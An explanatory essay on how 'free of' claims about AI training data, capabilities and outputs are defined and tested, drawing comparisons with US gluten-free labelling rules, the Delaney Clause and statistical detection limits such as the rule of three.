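# "Free of" claims for AI systems: how cut-offs for absent data, capabilities and harmful content are set and tested

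## What does it mean to say an AI system is free of something?

A free-of claim is a statement that a product, dataset, model or system does not contain, or cannot do, a named thing. For example, a baker may label a loaf "gluten-free" if its gluten content is below a legal limit. Developers, certifiers and regulators make similar claims about AI. A developer might report that it trained a model without pornography or home addresses, that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon, or that its chatbot does not write racist abuse. Each claim depends on a cut-off, the number below which the speaker treats the thing as absent, and on a test that found nothing above it.

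These examples are claims about different things. "Without pornography" is a data claim, about the model's training material. "Cannot help a novice" is a capability claim, about what the model can do when someone tries to make it. "Does not write racist abuse" is an output claim, about what reaches the user. People often take one kind of claim as proof of another, which causes most of the confusion.

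### Why one claim does not prove another

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in a huge body of text, the training data. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model refuse certain requests. Testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what the model can do. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Elicitation attempts to draw out a capability that a model may have but does not show by default, through better prompts, worked examples, tools or extra fine-tuning.

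A developer can drop a document from the training data and train the model again, but can't look the document up in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. Even retraining may not remove what the developer wants gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Spiderman. If a developer removed every copyrighted picture of him, the model might still draw something that resembles him, because such models generalise beyond their training data. Deletion also works only on separate items. A model may piece together how to synthesise a toxic molecule from thousands of harmless chemistry texts, so there is no single file to remove. A filter on the outputs can block the drawing, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

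There is a precise version of the data claim for a model that has already seen the unwanted data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for it. Call the full training set D, the part to remove F, and the rest R. A developer who alters the trained model has unlearned F if

distance(altered model, model trained from scratch on R) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. (Training involves chance, so strictly the distance is between two probability distributions over models.) The tolerance is a cut-off, and the baseline it applies to is not zero knowledge. A model that never saw F may still answer some questions about F correctly, having picked up the answers elsewhere. A model that refuses every such question will look cleaner on a test of disclosure and yet lie further from the baseline. Yoon and colleagues also give the opposite case,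 a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. Its developer stops it from reproducing them, but it still solves hard problems, and unless a model trained without the solutions could do the same, their influence is still there.

The distinction between a model and a system also matters for all three claims. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions and proposes that a model is the trained weights plus the architecture that puts them to use. A system is one or more models plus an interface, the settings and whatever else the seller attaches. A search tool, a database that the model reads from and a chatbot's standing instructions belong to the system. Small add-on sets of weights from fine-tuning belong to the model, and so, on this view, does the training data. Filters are harder to place because some are themselves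 trained networks.

Sellers do not follow this usage. As Sun and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. Regulators have the same difficulty. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. The disclosures changed the system, but any personal data that the model's weights had absorbed may have stayed there.

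### An invented chemistry assistant

Suppose a company builds a chemistry assistant called Alembic and wants to sell it as free of nerve-agent knowledge. It starts with 100 million documents, of which about 20,000 give steps for making nerve agents. Its filter removes 19,000 of these and misses 1,000. The company trains Alembic on what is left. The claim that the training data is free of such documents is false if taken literally. It is true if the company has set a cut-off of, say, 20 such documents per million, since Alembic's training set has about 10 per million. The company so far knows nothing about Alembic's capabilities or output.

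Next, the company tests Alembic on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about nerve agents, with no reference material. Guessing would get about 250 right, and Alembic gets 262. The company had decided beforehand that any score under 300 would count as absence of the capability, so by this test the capability claim is now true of the model on its own.

The company then fine-tunes Alembic to refuse and sends it 500 requests for help with a nerve agent, all of which it refuses. The output claim is therefore true for requests of that kind, but the refusals are not evidence for the capability claim. If the company had run the closed-book test after the refusal training, a low score could have meant either that Alembic lacked the knowledge or that it was refusing to share it. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation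 Safety Evaluations* that developers should test both before and after they add safeguards. A capable model that refuses may be acceptable behind a company's own interface, but not as a download, because a user who has the weights can train the refusals away. Alembic now appears to both lack the capability and refuse, which is the best case.

Then a customer buys the version with web search, and Alembic gets 840 of the same 1,000 questions right. The data claim is still true because the training set hasn't changed. The capability claim is still true of the model, but not of the system with search, which is what the customer bought. The output claim is false because, with the relevant pages available, Alembic answers requests it used to refuse.

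In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to do well without the abstract, but they did well with it. Further training that scrambles the network's processing of harmful text made the models fail even with the abstract. That defence also failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

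O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little to the open-book result, because a person with a search tool could often find the same pages without it. They also suggest that a company running its own model could make use of the gap by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. The label "free of nerve-agent knowledge" on Alembic would still mislead a buyer, because the product scores 840 out of 1,000.

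### The parts of a claim

Every free-of claim needs six things before anyone can check it. Here they are for Alembic, before the search tool.

| Part | Data claim | Capability claim | Output claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing named | Documents that give steps for making nerve agents | Correct answers to questions on nerve agents | Replies that give such steps |
| Denominator | Per million documents | Per 100 questions | Per 100 requests |
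| Cut-off | 20 | 30, where guessing gives 25 | 1 |
| Test | Hand check of a sample of the filtered text | 1,000 closed-book questions | 500 written requests |
| Scope | Main training set, without the fine-tuning data | Weights alone, before any buyer modifies them | Chat product, search off |
| Date | March 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |

A company that is vague about what its model is free of can claim almost anything. "Free of dangerous chemistry" might cover only step-by-step instructions, or also the general chemistry behind them, in which case Alembic would be useless as a chemistry assistant. Yoon and colleagues raise the same problem with a request to make a model "forget Stephen King", which could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or other people's writing about the films. Somebody has to choose among these meanings, because no measurement can show which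 is right.

Changing a cut-off's denominator, the total it is counted against, can turn a pass into a fail. Alembic's 1,000 leftover documents come to 10 per million documents, which meets a cut-off of 20 per million. But suppose each leftover document has 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the average document has 1,000. Counted by tokens, the leftover share is 50 per million, which fails the same cut-off. The denominator also matters for outputs. If one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful reply and each user sends 1,000 prompts a year, nearly one user in ten will get at least one harmful reply in a year.

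If a claim gives no cut-off, most readers will take "free" to mean zero. But a web-scale filter is unlikely to remove all the data it targets, and a model that knows nothing about a subject can still be expected to score above zero on a multiple-choice test by guessing.

How much a low score shows depends on the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that on WMDP-Bio, a widely used four-option benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons, a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore fail Alembic's 30 per cent cut-off on such a benchmark. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. Tests can also understate a capability when testers make too little effort to elicit it, and every test has a detection limit below which it will miss what is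 there. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim is only a claim about one test configuration if it does not describe the elicitation. In their audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, only 21.2 per cent of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

Meta's public statement on weapons risk from Llama 3.1 omits most of this. The company said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but as Bowen and colleagues complain, readers cannot tell whether Meta tested the model before or after adding safeguards, or by what method. Scope matters especially for Llama because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtered models and models that had only the scrambling defence looked about equally safe before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning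 on ordinary Wikipedia text removed the scrambling defence, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

The test date is the detail most often missing. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4 per cent of full-text papers stated when the evaluation took place, and they estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Even if a released model's weights never change, the search index, the standing instructions and the tricks that users know all do, so Alembic's June result doesn't show how it behaves in December.

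### Label cut-offs and trigger thresholds

A baker may call bread "gluten-free" only if its gluten content is under a set limit, which is a label cut-off. AI companies' safety policies use a different kind of limit, a trigger threshold, above which safeguards are required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Under the OpenAI policy in that comparison, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" level before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

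A model can stay below a threshold and still have some of the capability. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers models that give novices meaningful help with known threats, so a model that helps only experts can fall below it. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium", for example, because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Microsoft's lowest level for the same field includes both models that do not respond to such questions and models that offer only public information, so it does not distinguish unwillingness from lack of knowledge. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached, so any signatory can truthfully say that its model is below a threshold.

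An inconclusive test does not earn a seller the "free of" label, but it may already give a safety team reason to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. That finding covers what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", a much wider scope than a closed-book test of the weights.

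The companies set these cut-offs themselves and can change them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to revise the policy while Astra was under assessment. A statement that a model is "below High" should therefore give the version of the policy as well as the date.

### Process claims and product claims

A developer can say how it made a system or what a test of the finished system found. "We filtered nerve-agent documents out of the training data" is a process claim, and "Alembic scored 262 out of 1,000" is a product claim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a typical process claim: the developer removed duplicate text, sexual content and sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. Its description of the filters gives no figure for how much of this material remained. In 2025,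 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several leading developers mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had judged its success.

A process claim can be true even if the process worked badly. The company could print the same sentence about filtering if Alembic's filter had caught 2,000 of the 20,000 documents instead of 19,000. A product claim covers only what the testers thought to try, and Alembic's testers did not think of the search tool. To confirm what a filter removed, a checker needs the company's records or the training set, while anyone with access to Alembic and the thousand questions can rerun the closed-book test.

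## How did food labelling put a number on "free"?

The American rule for gluten-free food covers both how the food is made and what it contains. A baker who labels a loaf "gluten-free" must keep certain ingredients out of the recipe, and the loaf must contain less than 20 parts per million (ppm) of gluten, which is 20 milligrams per kilogram. Gluten is a group of proteins in wheat, rye and barley. It triggers an immune reaction that damages the small intestine in people with coeliac disease, an inherited disorder that affects somewhere between 0.4 and 1 per cent of Americans. The disease has no cure, so patients have to avoid gluten for life, and many rely on the label when they shop.

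Before 2013, "gluten-free" had no legal definition in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most packaged food there, generally considered a "free" claim false if the food contained any of the substance. In 2004 Congress told the agency to define "gluten-free". FDA (2007) proposed a limit of 20 parts per million (ppm) of gluten. FDA (2011), a safety assessment, supported a far lower limit, but FDA's *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Foods* (2013) kept 20 ppm.

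The rule's ingredient restrictions are stricter than its 20 ppm limit. A food made with any wheat flour cannot carry the label. Wheat starch is allowed, because processing removes most of the gluten, as long as the finished food stays below 20 ppm. So a soup with a pinch of wheat flour in its seasoning is disqualified even at 5 ppm, while a soup that picked up 15 ppm from shared machinery can be labelled gluten-free. FDA wanted makers to keep gluten as low as they reasonably could rather than treat the limit as an allowance to use up.

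### Four ways to set a threshold

A working group inside the agency had listed four ways to arrive at a number:

- take the smallest amount that the available laboratory tests can measure reliably;
- find the highest dose that did no harm in trials with patients, and divide it by a safety margin;
- estimate how many people would fall ill, and how badly, at each level of exposure;
- borrow a number from an exemption in some existing law.

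An outside advisory committee thought estimating the risk at each level of gluten was the strongest approach, provided there was enough data. But there were too few clinical trials and too little information on how much gluten patients eat. There was also no suitable existing exemption to adopt. That left the laboratory method and the safety margin, and FDA based its proposal on the laboratory method.

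Laboratories test for gluten with an ELISA (enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay), which uses antibodies that stick to a particular protein. The usual target is gliadin, which makes up about half of the gluten in wheat, so the laboratory infers the total from the gliadin it measures. By 2007 a European trial had validated one such test at 20 ppm. Some kits could detect less than that, but FDA pointed out in the final rule that nobody had shown their readings to be reliable at those levels across different kinds of food. In 2011 the agency planned to run two kits with different antibodies and require them to agree, which would make false positives and false negatives less likely.

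The weakness of this approach is that the limit depends on the test used. FDA gave the example of a kit validated at 160 ppm whose manufacturer was seeking validation at 5 ppm. An agency that followed the method mechanically would have set the limit at 160 ppm with the old kit and 5 ppm with the new one, though gluten does the same harm in both cases. By 2013 FDA had added the condition that it would reconsider 20 ppm only if tests could measure lower levels and new evidence showed that the limit failed to protect patients.

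### The safety assessment

For the assessment in the 2011 notice, FDA staff looked for trials in which researchers had given measured doses of gluten to people with coeliac disease. They took the highest dose that did no harm and divided it by 10, because some patients are more sensitive than others. Where a trial had only identified the lowest harmful dose, they divided that by 100, so a trial in which symptoms began at 1.5 mg a day would give a tolerable intake of 0.015 mg. FDA arrived at tolerable intakes, for both children and adults, of 0.4 mg a day for damage to the gut and similar bodily changes and 0.015 mg a day for symptoms such as diarrhoea and fatigue.

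To turn a daily intake into a limit for food, divide it by the weight of food:

limit (ppm) = tolerable intake (mg per day) ÷ food eaten (kg per day)

For someone who eats 500 g of gluten-free food a day, the limits would be 0.8 ppm and 0.03 ppm. The agency calculated limits for people at the 90th percentile of grain-food intake, assuming that every "gluten-free" product they ate contained the same concentration of gluten. The results ranged from 0.01 to 0.6 ppm, depending on the age group and the type of harm. (One passage of the final rule prints the upper figure as 0.06, but the rule gives 0.6 elsewhere, as does the 2011 notice.) The limit the agency adopted is 33 times the top of that range and 2,000 times the bottom.

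The sum also works in the other direction. Half a kilogram of food at 20 ppm carries 10 mg of gluten:

0.5 kg × 20 mg per kg = 10 mg

That is 25 times the tolerable intake for gut damage and more than 600 times the one for symptoms.

The clinical evidence supports the 20 ppm limit more strongly than those ratios suggest. In a study published in 2007, Catassi and colleagues gave 49 adults with coeliac disease a daily capsule containing 0, 10 or 50 mg of gluten for three months. The 50 mg dose damaged the lining of the gut. The 10 mg dose caused no clear damage on average, though one patient who took it relapsed. A 2008 review of such studies by Akobeng and Thomas, which the agency cited, found no single threshold that suited everyone but concluded that less than 10 mg a day was unlikely to do significant damage to gut tissue. A patient who eats 500 g a day of food right at the limit consumes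 10 mg of gluten, and one who eats a kilogram consumes 20 mg. In practice, most labelled food has much less gluten than the limit allows.

FDA gave several reasons for staying at 20 ppm. It could not enforce a lower limit without a validated test for it. The international food standards body, Codex Alimentarius, and the European Union had both settled on 20 ppm by then. FDA also considered the safety assessment conservative and highly uncertain. Finally, a much lower limit would leave fewer products on the market or raise prices, causing some patients to give up the diet and become sicker.

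The argument about supply is a good one, although the agency had little data for it. In 2011 it admitted that it did not know whether a lower limit would drive manufacturers away, and asked them for evidence. Its medical argument is weaker. In the 2011 notice, the agency acknowledged that highly sensitive patients might not be fully protected at levels between 0.01 and 20 ppm. Two years later it wrote that a lower limit "would not offer additional protection or clinical benefits". It relied on the opinions of coeliac researchers and on population studies, which its own staff had left out of the safety assessment because they gave no usable dose-response data. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, also in the final rule, that nothing showed food under 20 ppm put the large majority of patients at risk.

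Regulators also chose the number with celiac disease in mind. People with a wheat allergy can react to wheat protein at levels below 20 ppm. If a gluten-free product contains wheat starch and its label therefore has to mention wheat, the maker must add a note that the wheat has been processed to meet the gluten-free requirements. Without the note, the label would seem to contradict itself, and a person with an allergy might take "gluten-free" to mean the product contains no wheat.

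### Per kilogram or per serving

A limit of 20 ppm is a concentration, so it doesn't tell a patient how much gluten is in a meal. Many people who wrote to FDA found this confusing. FDA calculated that a one-ounce portion at 20 ppm contains 0.567 mg of gluten, and some correspondents wanted a figure like that on every packet. But a concentration limit has one practical advantage for manufacturers, which is that if every ingredient is below 20 ppm, the mixture must be too, whatever the recipe or portion size.

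A concentration limit also has to specify whether it applies to food as packaged or as prepared. Suppose a dried soup mix contains 60 ppm of gluten and the cook adds four times its weight in water. The prepared soup contains 12 ppm, which is under the limit. Some commenters wanted the label to apply to food as prepared, which would let this mix qualify. The agency chose food as packaged because people don't always prepare the mix as instructed, and may instead stir it into dips or use it as a seasoning.

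American rules set the limits for other "free" claims per serving. A food is "fat-free" if a standard serving has less than 0.5 g of fat, and a manufacturer may print "0 g trans fat" if a serving has less than 0.5 g of trans fat. European law sets most of these limits per 100 g.

| Claim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fat-free | Under 0.5 g per serving | At most 0.5 g per 100 g |
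| Sugar-free | Under 0.5 g per serving | At most 0.5 g per 100 g |
| Sodium-free | Under 5 mg per serving | At most 5 mg per 100 g |
| Gluten-free | Under 20 mg per kg | At most 20 mg per kg |

(For drinks, the European limits are per 100 ml.)

Cooking-oil spray shows how much it matters whether the limit applies per serving or per 100 g. The standard American serving is 0.25 g, or roughly a quarter of a second of spraying. Pure oil therefore has 0.25 g of fat per serving, which the label can declare as 0 g. The maker can also call the oil "fat-free" if a note by the ingredient list explains that it adds a trivial amount of fat. Someone who sprays a pan for three seconds gets 3 g of fat. Europe measures fat per 100 g, so the same oil has 100 g of fat, which is 200 times the limit.

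In general, the American rule permits this much in every 100 g of food:

permitted grams per 100 g = 50 ÷ serving size in grams

For a 0.25 g serving, the American limit works out to 200 g of fat per 100 g of food, so no product with that serving size could exceed it. The American and European limits are the same for a 100 g serving, and the American one is stricter for larger servings. A 360 ml soft drink with 0.5 g of sugar per 100 ml contains 1.8 g of sugar, so it can be labelled sugar-free in Europe but not in the United States.

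The per-serving rule also lets unlabelled amounts add up over a day. Someone who eats five servings of different snacks, each with 0.4 g of trans fat, eats 2 g in total, even though every packet is labelled as having zero. Europe has no matching "0 g" claim. Since 2021 it has instead limited industrial trans fat to 2 g per 100 g of fat, regardless of how the food is labelled.

### Foods that no test can check

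The 2013 rule did not address a problem that the agency already knew about. Gluten breaks into fragments during fermentation, as in beer, soy sauce and yogurt with added grain, and during hydrolysis, a chemical treatment that manufacturers use to make flavourings from plant protein. FDA's *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Fermented or Hydrolyzed Foods* (2020) explains that the usual tests then stop working because the standard version, a sandwich ELISA, needs two antibodies to attach to the same piece of protein, and a fragment may have room for only one.

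Another version, the competitive ELISA, needs just one attachment point, and some commenters urged the agency to accept it. The agency agreed it could give repeatable results but did not think anyone could interpret them. To convert a reading into parts per million, a laboratory compares the sample with a reference sample of broken-down gluten. The mix of fragments depends on the time, temperature and ingredients, so the mix in the reference may not match the mix in a particular beer. Also, the 20 ppm limit came from studies of whole gluten, and nobody knows whether a milligram of fragments does the same harm.

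In the validation studies, laboratories had mostly added ready-made gluten fragments to a finished food and checked whether the test detected them. That doesn't show whether the test would detect gluten that was there from the start and broke down during brewing. The antibody also fails to recognise some of the harmful fragments. For these reasons, FDA concluded that a negative result from the competitive test is not evidence that the gluten has gone, or even that there is less of it.

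The agency decided to check records instead. A manufacturer of fermented or hydrolysed food who uses the label must be able to show that the food, or each of its ingredients, was gluten-free before the process began. Test results or a supplier's certificate will do. The manufacturer must also have assessed whether gluten could get in during production and, if so, taken steps to keep it out. The company must keep the records for at least two years and let inspectors see and copy them. Without records, the label is unlawful even if the food contains no gluten.

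A brewer who starts with barley and uses enzymes to break down the gluten cannot meet the first requirement. But a different agency, the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, regulates most barley beer. Under its 2012 interim policy, brewers could say they had treated a beer to remove gluten, but had to add that nobody could verify its gluten content and that it might contain some.

Makers of chocolate and dairy products asked for an exemption because cocoa beans and milk naturally contain no gluten, and because cocoa farmers in remote regions ferment their beans straight after harvest. FDA refused because any food can pick up gluten from machinery or transport. Where the risk is low, however, it accepts simpler evidence, including information on how growers farm and keep crops apart.

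The agency uses a simpler test for distilled foods, such as some vinegars. Gluten does not evaporate, so proper distillation leaves it behind. Laboratories can't measure broken-down gluten accurately, but they can reliably tell whether a liquid contains any protein or protein fragments. If it contains neither, it contains no gluten. The agency could use this test only because it is valid for all protein and protein fragments, a broader category that includes gluten in any form.

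The duty to keep records ends for any food once the agency identifies a valid test for it. Until then, the gluten-free label on a bottle of soy sauce is a claim about how the sauce was made, like an AI developer's statement that it filtered its training data. Outsiders can check the label only because inspectors have a legal right to see the records.

### Zero tolerance and the Delaney Clause

Congress has also restricted food additives without setting a numerical cut-off. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Supporters argued that nobody could name a safe dose of a carcinogen, so the law should not set one.

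A ban on any amount of a substance still needs a test to enforce it, at least when the substance gets into food as a residue. In 1962 Congress made an exception for livestock drugs. Farmers could use a drug that caused cancer if government-approved tests found no residue of it in the meat. One of these drugs was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster. Farmers didn't change how they used DES, but as the tests improved, chemists began to find it in liver that would have passed the older tests. The FDA banned its use in livestock in 1979.

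Suppose a laboratory can detect one part per million of a substance, and two decades later it can detect one part per billion. A "none detected" rule is then a thousand times stricter, although Congress has not changed its wording and a milligram of the substance is no more dangerous than before. Similarly, under the "no detectable gluten" standard for labels in Australia and New Zealand, every improvement in the test kit tightens the rule, whether or not any patient benefits.

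In a rule it completed in 1987, the FDA reversed the procedure for livestock drugs. It first calculates the residue that would cause at most one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime, then requires a test that can detect that amount. "No residue" thus came to mean a residue whose risk was below a chosen level.

The courts did not let regulators do the same everywhere. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's approval of two colourings, although the estimated lifetime cancer risk from one of them was 1 in 19 billion. It held that the Delaney Clause had no exception for trivial risks. Another court ruled the same way on pesticide residues in processed food in 1992. Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the clause and requiring "a reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. The clause still covers additives and colourings. In January 2025 the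 FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the colouring Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

### Strict zero or a stated tolerance

The best argument for a strict zero is that people understand it. Many people who wrote to the agency about gluten thought that "free" should mean none, or that manufacturers should at least disclose traces on the label. A true zero also protects the most sensitive patients, and it makes portion size irrelevant because eating more of the food adds none of the substance. It leaves no number for industry to lobby over. Refusing to pick a number is also defensible when nobody knows how harm varies with dose, as with carcinogens in 1958.

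A regulator that forbids any amount of a substance in practice enforces the detection limit of whichever test it uses, and may not tell the public what that limit is. A strict zero can also backfire. In 1987 the National Research Council described a "Delaney paradox", in which the Delaney clause kept newer pesticides off the market because of tiny cancer risks while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use under earlier approvals. A strict zero for gluten would probably leave patients with fewer foods they can identify and eat.

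For a food like bread, a stated tolerance seems the better choice. Flour dust travels, no one can demonstrate its complete absence, and patients need bread they can buy. But the case for a tolerance depends on people being able to find out what it is, and the agency's reasoning on this point was less convincing. It decided against requiring a line such as "does not contain 20 ppm or more gluten" next to the claim, partly because a manufacturer whose food had under 5 ppm might seem to be selling food with nearly 20. But shoppers can't tell those two foods apart from the words "gluten-free" alone either. Manufacturers may print the measured amount, but the agency did not require it because they would have to test every batch and keep reprinting labels.

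Some commenters proposed several grades of label, such as "Gluten-5" and "Gluten-20". FDA rejected the idea because it expected the grades to confuse people and because no validated test could tell such foods apart. Australia and New Zealand do have a second grade, "low gluten", which allows up to 200 ppm, and the European Union has "very low gluten", which allows up to 100 ppm.

### How well the label works

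Oats don't contain the kind of gluten found in wheat, but without controls they can be contaminated by grains that do, because farmers grow, store and transport them alongside each other. FDA cited a 2004 study by Thompson in which 10 of 12 samples from three American brands contained between 12 and 1,861 ppm of gluten. Hernando and colleagues tested 108 oat products from Europe, the United States and Canada, and 61 per cent had more than 200 ppm. Two manufacturers told the agency that they could avoid contamination with measures such as certified seed, buffer strips of 25 or 30 feet around the fields, and separate mills.

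Foods that carry the label are much more likely to meet the limit. In 2015 Sharma, Pereira and Williams of the FDA published a survey of 275 foods labelled gluten-free in the United States, of which only three exceeded 20 ppm. They also tested 186 unlabelled foods that listed no wheat, rye or barley among their ingredients, and 36 of these, about one in five, exceeded 20 ppm on at least one of two test kits. The Canadian surveys that the FDA cited in 2013 also found that most labelled samples were below 20 ppm.

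The American rule does not require manufacturers to test their food or have it certified, but some pay for private certification. The Gluten-Free Certification Organization, the best-known American scheme, sets its limit at 10 ppm, tests products and inspects factories. At that limit, 500 g of food contains 5 mg of gluten, compared with 10 mg at the legal limit of 20 ppm. But in 2013 the agency knew of no test validated below 20 ppm across a wide range of foods, so a certifier's reading of 12 ppm or 8 ppm was then less trustworthy than a reading at the legal limit.

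## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

A test that finds nothing shows that the true amount is probably below some level, which depends on the test. Chemists worked out how to calculate this level in the 1960s because their instruments give readings even when the substance is absent. A radiation counter beside an empty dish, for example, still clicks because of background radiation. A laboratory therefore has to decide how far a reading must rise above the background to count as a detection. It also has to know how much of the substance a sample must contain before the test will reliably detect it.

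In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, gave these quantities separate names. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a later account of his paper, describes the confusion he found. He applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same radioactivity measurement, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. He defined three levels instead:

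- the critical level is the reading above which the laboratory reports the substance as detected;
- the detection limit is the smallest true amount that will reliably produce a reading above the critical level;
- the quantification limit is the smallest true amount that the laboratory can measure with a stated precision, usually 10 per cent.

All three depend on how much the readings vary when the sample contains none of the substance. Call the standard deviation of those readings σ. If the laboratory knows its average background well, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of a miss, then:

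critical level = 1.645 σ

detection limit = 3.29 σ

quantification limit = 10 σ

The formulas assume that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread at every concentration. If the true amount is exactly at the critical level, random error will push the reading below that level half the time, and the test will miss it. To make misses rarer, the laboratory adds a second margin of 1.645 σ, which makes the detection limit twice the critical level.

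Currie's own example was a ten-minute count with a background of 20 counts a minute, or 200 in total. Radioactive counts vary by roughly the square root of their number, so σ is about 14. The critical level is 23 counts above background, so the laboratory would report a total of 220 as "not detected". The detection limit is 49 counts above background (slightly more than 3.29 σ, because larger counts vary more), and the quantification limit is 200 above background. The detector registered only a tenth of the decays, so a source had to produce about 490 decays in ten minutes for the laboratory to detect it reliably. The laboratory would miss a source half as strong nearly half the time.

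Many chemists used a single limit of 3 σ both to decide whether a substance was present and to state the smallest amount they could reliably detect. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, points out that this limit gives a false alarm in only about one in 700 blank samples but misses half of the samples that are right at the limit. He also warns that "not detected" does not demonstrate absence, and recommends that laboratories report the estimated value and its uncertainty instead of zero.

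### The rule of three

The arithmetic is simpler when the background is zero, because any count is then a detection. If a sample produces three counts on average, the chance that it produces none is e⁻³, or 5 per cent, so the detection limit is three counts. The same limit applies to DNA tests. *Understanding the qPCR Standard Curve* (Kubista, Forootan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the portion of liquid in the test tube must contain three target molecules on average for 95 per cent of tests to come out positive. With an average of one molecule, 37 per cent of the tubes contain none. A more sensitive instrument wouldn't help with those tubes, so the laboratory has to test more liquid or concentrate the sample.

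Many safety tests of AI systems also count events against a background of roughly zero. A tester sends n prompts and counts the harmful replies. Suppose each prompt has the same chance p of getting a harmful reply, whatever happens with the others. The chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

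(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Doctors call the result the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to apply it to any reported complication rate of zero. The rule is accurate enough for more than about 30 trials. For fewer, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better.

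If a test of 520 prompts finds no harmful replies, the upper confidence bound is therefore 0.57 per cent, or one harmful reply in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14 per cent, or one in 701. A tester needs about 300,000 trials without a harmful reply to lower it to one in 100,000. Alembic, the invented chemistry assistant, refused all 500 requests for help with a nerve agent, so its bound is 0.6 per cent. That meets the company's cut-off of 1 reply per 100 requests but would not meet one of 1 per 1,000.

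The bound is the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out, not an estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt such bounds out of caution can go wrong when they use them in later calculations. A team that took 0.57 per cent as its forecast would expect 57 harmful replies in 10,000. If the team instead began by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updated on the 520 clean results, its forecast would be 1/522, or about 19 in 10,000. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 10. The article advises using everything already known about the rate and reporting the full range of uncertainty. That makes sense for a company's internal decisions, but the bound is still the better figure for a public label, because a seller could choose a starting assumption that lowers the forecast.

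### How often a bad system passes

False certification happens when a system gets a clean test result although its true rate is at or above the cut-off. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) calculates how often systems would pass red-team tests of various sizes, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The table gives the chance of a clean test.

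| True rate of harmful replies | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts will pass more than half of the systems exactly at the cut-off. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts to bring that share below 5 per cent.

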